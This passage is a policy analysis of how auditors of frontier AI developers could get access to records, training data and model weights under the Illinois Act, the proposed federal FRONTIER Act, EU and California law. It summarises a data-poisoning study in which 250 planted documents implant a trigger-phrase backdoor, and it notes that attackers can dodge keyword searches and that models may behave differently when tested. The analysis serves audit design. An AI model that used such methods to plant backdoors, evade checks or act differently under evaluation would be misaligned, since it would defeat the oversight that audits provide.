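The Act also lets the developer impose "security protocols" on the auditor. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything, and require all reading to take place on its premises. These protocols must serve to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the Act does not require them to be reasonable or limited to what is necessary.

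Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run new safety tests before employees start using any substantially changed model. The auditor spends three days in a supervised room where the developer has banned notes, reads the records of 60 changes and finds four without tests. When the auditor raises this, the developer replies that those four changes were minor. To answer, the auditor needs to know exactly which four they were and what was recorded about each.

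A year later, an investigator from the attorney general's office wants to know how the auditor chose the 60 changes, whether anyone looked at the rest, and why the final report called the lapse immaterial. The auditor has no file to show. PCAOB inspections depend on workpapers. If Illinois created a similar inspector for AI auditors, that inspector could do little except ask the auditors what they remembered.

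The Act supports an argument against a complete ban on notes. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", accountants' term for their own professional rules, which require auditors to document their work. An auditor could therefore turn down a job that came with such a ban, or treat the ban as a scope limitation and decline to say that the company had complied. The argument would be a good one in court, but the developer can hire a less strict auditor instead.

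Developers have reasons to worry about auditors' notes. Notes that explained how to get around a model's safeguards would be dangerous if they leaked, and confidential findings can be stolen, as the theft of the OCC's email shows. But the auditor could leave the notes in a locked room at the company, or write down only file numbers and dates, as financial auditors do for a sample of invoices.

Both solutions depend on the company keeping the original records, and the Act doesn't require that either. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years, and must keep anything it redacts from a publication for five years. It has no duty to keep the test logs and emails that the auditor read, whereas drug makers must keep their batch records.

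### What Illinois officials may see

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the company must show it to them, but again with redactions, so they see roughly what the public sees.

The company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The Act doesn't give any official the power to review the redacted text and overrule the company.

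The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' work papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. Legislators evidently expected this to happen sometimes, but the Act doesn't require the company or the auditor to hand them over. The attorney general could presumably demand them in a lawsuit. That would require grounds for suing, which the redactions might conceal.

Officials also have other sources of information. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Employees who work on these risks can take concerns to the agency or the attorney general, and the company must not punish them for it.

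### The price of refusing

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company large enough to fall under the Act, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

It is unclear whether withholding records from an auditor would trigger a penalty. The Act penalizes a company that fails to have an audit performed "as required", and the attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access doesn't qualify. The company would answer that it hired an auditor and received a signed report. The auditor has to state the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed, but doesn't have to list the records the company withheld.

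Illinois could have enforced its audit requirement more strongly. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which covers details such as its owners and addresses. If the filing had to include a completed audit, a developer without one could not lawfully operate there and would be in much the same position as a listed company without an audit opinion. But the audit and disclosure requirements are separate, and the penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day.

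The ban on misleading statements is better because it isn't limited to public ones, so it appears to cover what a developer tells its auditor about catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework. A company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

### The federal bill's compliance audit

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill. It has six sponsors from both parties and went to two House committees on July 23, with no further action as of early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

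CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's endorsement of the bill in September. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and called for changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The bill would create two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly compliance audit for developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework.

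Much of the bill's wording matches the Illinois Act, including the list of restrictions a developer may place on notes and copies. But the bill would go further than the Act by letting an auditor demand "timely" access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials, so a company could not comply by handing over documents and refusing interviews. Refusal would also bring higher penalties, up to $1 million for any violation of this part of the bill. Each day would count as a new violation, so a company that denied its auditor access for a year could owe up to $365 million.

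The bill is inconsistent about whether the government gets an unredacted copy of the compliance audit. One passage requires the developer to send officials a redacted copy, as in Illinois. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. A developer would rely on the first passage because it specifically covers audit reports, and the Under Secretary would rely on the second. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding one sentence to the bill.

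### The licensed assessor

The second kind of audit is for "very large" developers, those that took in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO would judge both whether the company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate.

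An IVO would have the same broad access to records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but they would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, much as a financial auditor reports a scope limitation, but the bill attaches no automatic consequence to such a limit.

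At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before the government read them. The company would then have 14 days to explain in writing how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the plan was good enough. By day 30, the company would have to send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. Officials who thought a redaction went too far could ask the Under Secretary to compare it with the full text.

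Both the IVO and the developer would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and show them to the Under Secretary and the US attorney general on request. This would fill the biggest gap in the Illinois Act. In the example of the four untested changes, an official could read the evidence and judge whether the IVO had drawn the right conclusion.

The file's usefulness would depend on its contents, but the bill does not define "supporting materials" or require a file that an experienced outsider could follow. A developer might argue that supporting materials include only what the developer had allowed the IVO to take away. The bill orders regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could use them to close this gap.

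The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke the license of an IVO that failed in its duties. Unlike the PCAOB, the Under Secretary would have no fixed schedule for inspecting IVOs.

The bill's penalty section also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It lists the subsections whose violation can cost a very large developer $1 million a day. The list includes the duty to give the IVO access but omits the duties to keep supporting materials and to show them to the government. Yet it includes a subsection that a developer could hardly violate, which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. The US attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the omitted duties, but that would do little good once a company had deleted its records.

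Sharing reports with those state attorneys general creates another risk of leaks. One passage of the bill appears to let them receive full assessment reports, while another gives them redacted ones. The bill exempts the reports from the federal public-records law but doesn't mention state public-records laws, which vary.

A very large developer would need both kinds of audit. It could forbid its compliance auditor from taking notes on records about which its IVO had to preserve evidence.

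### What would happen to the Illinois audits?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Illinois could argue that a duty already in its law isn't new. But the ban on enforcement suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws too.

The bill could create a period without required audits. Its bar on state rules would take effect on enactment, but the first federal compliance audits would not be due for a year, and the first IVO assessments would have to wait until the Under Secretary licensed an IVO with capacity for a client. If Congress passed the bill in late 2027, Illinois's first audits might never take place, and no federal compliance audit would replace them until late 2028.

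The bill also bars states from requiring developers to give auditors access to model weights, training data, source code or test results. Its own access provisions don't mention weights, training data or source code, so an auditor seeking them would have to show that they fell under "all other information reasonably necessary" for the work.

### What can the European Commission demand?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep documentation, including where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. The European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, but the Act does not require developers to hire an auditor every year. The Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026.

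If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can request access through the developer's API or other technical means, "including source code". It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so the regulator chooses the examiners, as in an FDA inspection, whereas in Illinois the company chooses them.

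A developer that refuses to supply documents or give access to its model can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

National authorities get more explicit powers over "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They can have full access to the data a developer used to train and test the system. They can see source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found the data, documents and other tests insufficient. The CFTC's critics wanted similar limits on access to trading firms' source code. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

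Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the authorities, and anyone else involved in applying it, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, and they must secure it against hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion would have limited the damage at the OCC, but it may also prevent someone who later doubts the Commission's conclusion from checking it against the same evidence. The article itself sets no penalty for a leak.

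### California's proposals

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Two other California bills dealt with the auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits, so a developer that disliked an organization's questions could have withdrawn and lost only that protection. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This would have helped companies and officials avoid bad auditors, but it would not have given auditors access to any developer's records.

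### The American rules side by side

| | FDA drug inspection | PCAOB inspection | Illinois audit | IVO assessment (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | Accounting firm's consent when it registers | Statute, for an auditor the developer hires | Statute, for a licensed body the developer hires |
| Cost of refusal | Drug becomes illegal to sell; criminal penalties | Loss of registration, and with it all listed clients | Unclear; at most $1 million the first time | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order |
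| Copying and notes | Inspectors may take copies | Inspectors keep what they need | Developer may forbid both | Developer may set only narrow limits |
| Review of the auditor | GAO studies the program as a whole | The SEC oversees the PCAOB | None | Under Secretary can read the file, order a repeat or revoke the license |
| Publication | Redacted reports and warning letters | Part of each report, without clients' names | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; officials can challenge redactions |
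| Penalty for leaks | Prison, fines and dismissal | Discipline; the KPMG criminal cases collapsed | None in the Act; contract only | None specified; contract and perhaps the license |

The Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act are both weakest on preventing leaks. Neither includes a secrecy rule like the one that binds the FDA's private reviewers. Both leave developers to protect themselves by contract, which may be one reason they let developers restrict what auditors write down. A criminal penalty for leaks would weaken the case for banning auditors' notes.

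The penalties for refusing access also differ in kind. A company that refuses an FDA or PCAOB inspector risks its whole business, while an AI developer would pay a fine and keep selling. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but refusing access to records would not be enough on its own to justify a suspension.

### Models below the threshold

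None of these audit duties applies unless a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

Both American texts count later rounds of training as well as the first, but this doesn't fix the problem with the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes those later rounds too. A commenter there noted that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

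Given its revenue, Anthropic would need only one such model to come under the Illinois Act. But the framework that the auditor checks has to cover only the company's frontier models, so Claude models below the threshold could fall outside the audit. A rival whose models all stayed below the threshold would not need an auditor, however capable those models were.

Developers can also keep a model below the threshold by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's first training and 3 × 10^25 for later rounds. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. The company then trains a smaller model on that model's answers, using 4 × 10^25 operations. The smaller model may be nearly as good, but it is probably not covered, because the definition counts only the computing used to train and modify the model itself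 and leaves out what was used on the larger one. An article on the law firm Cravath's website gives distillation as one reason models trained with less computing can pose similar risks.

The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but allows only increases. In Illinois, the agency can recommend legislative changes in a yearly report, starting in 2029.

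The EU's stricter rules start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028. The EU also has more room to adjust, because the Commission can change the threshold or apply the stricter rules to a particular model below it.

Legislators could instead base coverage on spending alone. The FRONTIER Act already includes a test of how much a company spends on AI, and without the computing threshold, that test would still catch a large developer with efficient methods. It would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Testing what models can do would be more direct, but someone would have to test models from companies the law doesn't yet cover.

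A threshold based on computing power also relies on the developer's own count of how much it used. An outsider who doubted that count would need the training logs to check it, but under the Illinois Act, only the auditor of a company that already accepts that it is covered can see them.

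## Where does the comparison fail for training data?

An auditor working under the Illinois Act could reasonably ask to see a model's training data, because a developer's claims about what the model can't do may depend on what the data doesn't include. The nearest equivalent in a drug factory is the batch record, which also shows what went into a product. One inspector can read a batch record from start to finish and compare it with a specification, but nobody can do that with a large model's training data.

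| | Batch record | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually tens or hundreds of pages | Often trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Form | Regulations list what it must contain | No required form |
| What a reader can check it against | Master instructions and the drug's specifications | Mostly the developer's own claims |
| Who wrote the contents | The manufacturer | Mostly other people |
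| Comparable records | Earlier lots of the same drug | Few, since a developer usually trains a large model in full only once |

Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250,000 working years to read 10 trillion of them.

Training data also has no required form, which makes it harder to audit. Developers delete duplicates, filter out poor text, and may train a model on some sources several times and on others only in part. The files a company collected can therefore differ substantially from the data used in training, and an auditor needs to know which version they are examining. The European Union prescribes a form only for a public summary, in which large developers list the top 10 percent of the websites they copied, ranked by amount of content.

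Training data also has no approved recipe. An inspector knows that a tablet with 84 percent of its active ingredient has failed if the minimum is 90 percent, but no comparable limit exists for how many insulting posts or pages about viruses make a training set defective. A few things, such as images of child abuse, are illegal to possess at all. For most of the rest, an auditor needs a developer's promise to check, such as a promise to leave out the conversations of users who had opted out.

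A drug company is usually the only party with a reason to keep its batch record secret, but training data may also matter to the people whose work or personal information it contains. A novelist may want the developer to admit that the data includes her books, while a patient may not want anyone, including an auditor, to read his medical history. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from the advocacy group CAIDP, objects that xAI claims trade-secret protection for material it got from other people. The objection is fair for any single book or photograph, but a compilation can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public, and the choice and mix of sources may be valuable.

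For personal information, the patient charts in a clinical trial are a better comparison than the batch record. FDA inspectors can read the charts, but doctors have to reveal patients' names only in limited circumstances. An AI auditor could work with names masked and ask to see specific names when necessary.

### How many documents would an auditor have to read?

Suppose a training set contains 10 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and an attacker has planted 250 of them to make the model misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, needed no more than the smallest. Planting a dangerous behavior instead of harmless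 gibberish, or attacking a much larger model, might require more documents.

One document in 40 million is a plant. If the auditor reads *n* documents chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one plant is 1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)ⁿ:

| Documents read | Chance of seeing a planted one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 million | 2.5% |
| 28 million | 50% |
| 120 million | 95% |

One person reading a document a minute would need about 1,000 working years to get through 120 million documents. The reader would also have to recognize the planted document, which might look like any other badly formatted web page.

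A clean sample isn't very reassuring either. An auditor who reads a million documents and finds nothing can say with 95 percent confidence only that the whole set contains fewer than about 30,000 planted documents, when the attacker needed just 250.

Random sampling works much better for common problems. If one document in 1,000 contains someone's home address, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such document. Drug makers can also learn a lot from small samples, because they blend their powders so that each tablet resembles the others. AI companies don't make the documents in a training set resemble each other, and planted documents are very different from the rest.

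For rare material, an auditor should have a computer search everything. If the auditor knows the secret phrase, an exact search of all 10 billion documents will find every copy. If not, a program can flag suspicious documents for people to read. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the planted documents and wrongly flags one innocent document in 10,000. It would flag 225 planted documents and about a million innocent ones. The auditor would need to read only about 13,300 of these, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one planted document. At a minute each, that would take one person less than six weeks.

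David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this approach in 2023 on LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than 5 billion captioned images. He used the collection's own scores for unsafe content to narrow the search, then compared the remaining images with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. He found more than 3,000 suspected cases. A random sample of a million images would have had less than an even chance of including any of them.

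Courts have combined the two methods. The protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* called for two samples of ChatGPT conversations, each with 5 million rows. OpenAI would then search them for the word "paywall" and for the names and web addresses of the newspapers suing it. The conversations were records of the chatbot's use, not training data, but the same method would work for training data.

Targeted search fails if the auditor looks for the wrong thing, and an attacker who knows which words the search program flags can avoid them. Records of where each part of the data came from help because they let the auditor concentrate on sources that outsiders could easily have altered.

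### Why the same data can produce different models

An auditor who read every training document would still not know how the model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the model's design, training settings and learning method. These models can differ in accuracy, fairness and how well they handle unusual inputs. Two models trained on the same old job applications might be equally accurate overall but make their mistakes about different groups of applicants.

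For this reason, Cen and Alur doubt that strict rules about what training data contains would usually work as intended. A developer could supply equal numbers of documents about men and women and still end up with a biased model. They conclude that it is often impossible to establish a system's behavior from its data alone.

Drug ingredients partly share this limitation, since good powder pressed too hard may make tablets that dissolve too slowly. But the batch record covers the manufacturing process as well as the ingredients, and the company must show that the process gives consistent results. An AI auditor would need the training code, settings and logs for a comparable view. Even then, the auditor would have no series of earlier lots to show normal variation, and so would have to test the finished model.

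### What can the data settle?

Training data can settle some narrower questions better than any test of the model, such as where the material came from and on what terms the developer got it. If a company says it licensed a set of medical textbooks, an auditor can compare the files with the contract. Cen and Alur think examining how developers acquire and clean data can encourage better habits, even where it can't predict how the model will behave.

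Developers often publish a "knowledge cutoff", roughly the date of the latest material in the training data, and auditors could check this claim against the data itself. A model with a June cutoff may have been trained on plenty of June news but no medical research from after the previous autumn. The data would show that gap, which a doctor relying on the model would want to know about.

An auditor may also ask whether the model saw the test questions during training. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the auditor finds that 400 of them were in its training data. It got 392 of those 400 right, or 98 percent, and 508 of the other 600, or 85 percent. The 85 percent is probably the better measure of its ability, unless the 400 happened to be easier. A developer can discover such a problem too late to fix it. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that a bug had left some test material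 in GPT-3's training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

An auditor can also check for poisoning, within the limits described above, and for material the developer promised to exclude. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows why exclusion could matter. The researchers filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the effect withstood considerable later training meant to instill that knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. So an auditor who confirms that a developer filtered its data has verified a precaution, but can't infer that the model is harmless.

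If a developer promises to keep banned documents out of its training data, an auditor can show that it broke the promise by finding a single copy of one. Showing that the developer kept the promise is harder, because the auditor needs the complete data and a search that would recognize a paraphrase or a translation.

### Inspecting training data under court order

Outsiders have already inspected AI companies' training data in copyright lawsuits, where courts can make a company show evidence to its opponents. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors examine its training data, which Futurism describes as the first time the company had let any outsider do so. The representatives had to work in a secure room in San Francisco, on a computer with no internet connection. A federal magistrate judge adopted these terms, according to *Order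 Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (Law360, 2024).

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) is a later, more detailed protocol from the suit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. It covers data that Microsoft held for the later rounds of training OpenAI's models. The publishers' lawyers and experts must give five days' notice, show identification and sign a log. They can't bring phones or cameras, and Microsoft may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies the data.

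The protocol is stricter than an FDA inspection, where inspectors take copies away, but fairer to the people examining the records than the Illinois Act. The publishers' experts may take notes on a separate computer and take them away at the end of each day. They can't copy the training data into the notes, but they can record file names, numbers of matches and other statistics. They can ask to use their own search software, and Microsoft can't unreasonably refuse. If given notice, Microsoft must also make a reasonable effort to let searches run around the clock for several days.

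If the experts need an extract for a court filing, they save it and its exact location in the data in a special folder. Microsoft has seven business days to provide it or object. The two sides must discuss any objection within three business days, and if they can't agree, a judge decides. An AI auditor could work under nearly the same rules and leave a file that a later reviewer could follow, as long as the developer kept the data.

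Some courts have gone further. In one case described in Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the judge ordered another AI developer to produce its dataset and told the parties to file an updated security plan under seal.

Access on these terms can still go badly. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court in the publishers' suit that it had no efficient tool for searching its training data, and proposed that the publishers search it themselves in a closed "sandbox" in San Francisco. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software, stopped running searches, and later erased their programs and results from one of the machines. OpenAI said at the time that the loss followed a change the publishers had requested, and the publishers' lawyers said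 they had no reason to think it was deliberate.

The publishers' more serious accusation is that OpenAI could search for their articles all along and had already done so. They base this on an OpenAI employee's April 2026 testimony, much of which is blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the search tool the publishers asked about did not work in a way that matched their request. If the accusation is right, the publishers spent months in a locked room looking for information that OpenAI could have given them. The motion gives only one side of the dispute.

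An auditor could avoid some of this by asking the developer, early and in writing, what searches it has already run and what tools it used. A false answer would then be easier to punish under a rule like the Illinois ban on misleading statements.

In the same suit, OpenAI had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, using software to remove private information. According to the News Plaintiffs, its first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the result unusable. OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version in January 2026. An auditor that received masked training data could have the same problem, so it should be able to test the masking on a small sample first.

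*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes the case against OpenAI as a potential landmark for copyright. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling that could decide some or all of the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

Looking for one newspaper's articles is much easier than listing every copyrighted work in a training set. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the necessary information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically get it. This is plausible, because a web page doesn't reliably state who owns each photograph and paragraph on it. But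 the difficulty of making a full list is a poor reason to refuse an auditor who has a list of particular works to look for.

### California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. It applies to systems that the public can use, including ones released since 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), these include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data was collected, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law does not expressly require developers to list individual works, and it exempts a few kinds of system, such as those made only for national defense.

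Outsiders can read the summary but not the data behind it. An auditor could check the claims in the summary. For example, if a developer says it collected data only until March, the auditor could test that by searching the data for events in May.

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and posted a short disclosure of its own the next day. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, the kind of claim Monsanto made about its pesticide data. It also argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries without suing, as Hattingh notes.

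On March 4, 2026, a federal district judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He accepted that datasets, and details about them, could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the AI industry in general. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

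xAI came closer on free speech. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI product to use, and he therefore applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his view that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which fell short of the likelihood it needed. He found the record too thin to decide whether the law was too vague.

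xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. One of the appeals judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the main constitutional questions open.

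xAI argues that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals what data to collect. That could be true of an unusual source, though not of the fact that a company copied much of the public web. The argument is weaker against a confidential audit. The First Amendment claim would also be harder to make there, since the judge distinguished rules that make a company address the public from rules that make it report to the government.

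### Is this the data the developer used?

An auditor in a secure room sees only what the developer has put on the computer. The developer could show the auditor a clean dataset and train its model on a different one.

A partial remedy is to make the developer commit to its data before training starts. A program can compute a fingerprint, or hash, from any file: a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer could deposit its fingerprints with a third party without handing over the data. An auditor could later recompute them from the developer's files and see whether anything had changed.

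One fingerprint can cover the whole set. The developer combines the fingerprints of its 10 billion documents in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one is left. To prove later that a document belongs to the set, the developer needs to reveal only that document and 34 other fingerprints, because 34 rounds of pairing are enough for up to 17 billion documents.

This proves that the developer had the data on a certain date. To check that the developer also trained on it, the auditor needs the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that a verifier start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating the entire run would be far too expensive for a large model,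 so the verifier checks only some stretches.

The auditor then faces the sampling problem again. Suppose the logs divide a run into 1,000 stretches, and the auditor repeats 10 of them, chosen at random, using about 1 percent of the original computation. If the developer used undeclared data in 50 stretches, the auditor has about a 40 percent chance of picking at least one of them, but only a 1 percent chance if the developer used it in a single stretch.

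The comparison is also inexact because computer chips round numbers in slightly different ways. An honest repeat may not give identical weights, so the auditor has to allow some difference. Later researchers, including some of the original team, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this allowance to forge a record. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found a way to make three types of chip give exactly the same results and demonstrated it on models with up to 117 million weights.

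*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a check that takes less computation. Models tend to do slightly better on text they have just seen than on similar text they haven't, so a verifier can test each checkpoint on the data the developer says came just before it. If the model shows no sign of having seen that data recently, the log is probably false. In the experiments, which included a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the method caught many kinds of faked record. But it was not designed to catch a developer that secretly added a small amount of data, so 250 planted documents could go undetected.

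GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was about 1,400 times larger than that version of GPT-2. The idea might work as well on larger models, but the auditor would have to handle enormous checkpoints, each a nearly finished copy of the product. Cryptographers can avoid showing the auditor anything but a mathematical proof attached to each step of training. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for a model with 10 million weights, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

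A cruder check resembles a drug inspector's comparison of ingredients with yield. For the usual type of language model, training takes roughly six calculations for each weight and each token. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens should therefore take about 6 × 10^24 calculations. If the machines logged 9 × 10^24, the developer has to explain the extra 3 × 10^24. Failed runs and experiments might account for them, or the developer might have used 5 trillion tokens that it didn't declare. This check could expose a hidden dataset only if it was large.

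A fingerprint can't restore data that the developer has deleted. According to the News Plaintiffs, the authors suing OpenAI planned a separate motion over its alleged destruction of data related to books.

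## Where does the comparison fail for model weights and internals?

People can read the documents in a training set, however large it is, but a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Neither a drug factory nor a company's accounts contain anything like them. Weights are easier to steal than a drug, which is a reason to limit what auditors can take away. They are also much harder to read than a ledger, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Both problems limit what auditors can learn, even with full access.

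### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a drug's formula still needs a factory and the FDA's approval to sell the drug, and the original maker has legal protection that doesn't depend on secrecy. A US patent generally lasts 20 years from the date of application, and the maker has to publish the invention to get it. A competitor who bribed an inspector for the formula would therefore gain little, since the patent probably contains it already. The FDA also gives makers data exclusivity. For five years after it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it generally won't accept a competitor's application that relies on the maker's trial data. For biological drugs, it won't approve a copy for 12 years. The manufacturing process is often more worth stealing than the formula, but the thief would still need a factory to use it.

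A stolen model works as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes expensive chips, but cloud companies rent those by the hour. The thief can also train the model to ignore its safeguards.

The law also protects weights less well than it protects drug formulas. A patent on the weights themselves would make little sense, because the developer would have to publish them. It isn't settled whether US copyright covers them, since copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Trade-secret law lets the developer sue a thief, but weights that become public are no longer a trade secret. In these respects, weights are more like the source code that trading firms refused to show the CFTC than like a drug formula.

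The risk of theft is a good argument against giving an auditor a copy of the weights, but a weak one against letting an auditor use them. Nobody can memorize a trillion numbers the way a drug inspector can memorize a recipe, so an auditor would have to move a very large file to steal the weights, and the developer can make that difficult. If the developer limited the auditor's results to one gigabyte a day, which is far more text than anyone could read, smuggling out a terabyte would take 1,000 days. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would reduce that to 250 days, during which somebody might still notice.

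Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. They say the auditor can still use every technique that full white-box access allows, including further training and attacks calculated from the model's internals.

Limits on copying don't remove all the risks. An auditor can still remember smaller secrets, such as the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a malicious evaluator could misuse a model without taking a copy, for example by getting help with a cyberattack from a version that never refuses requests. An evaluator who studies the filters that block dangerous answers learns how to get around them. A developer would therefore also need to log what auditors do.

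### What does deeper access add?

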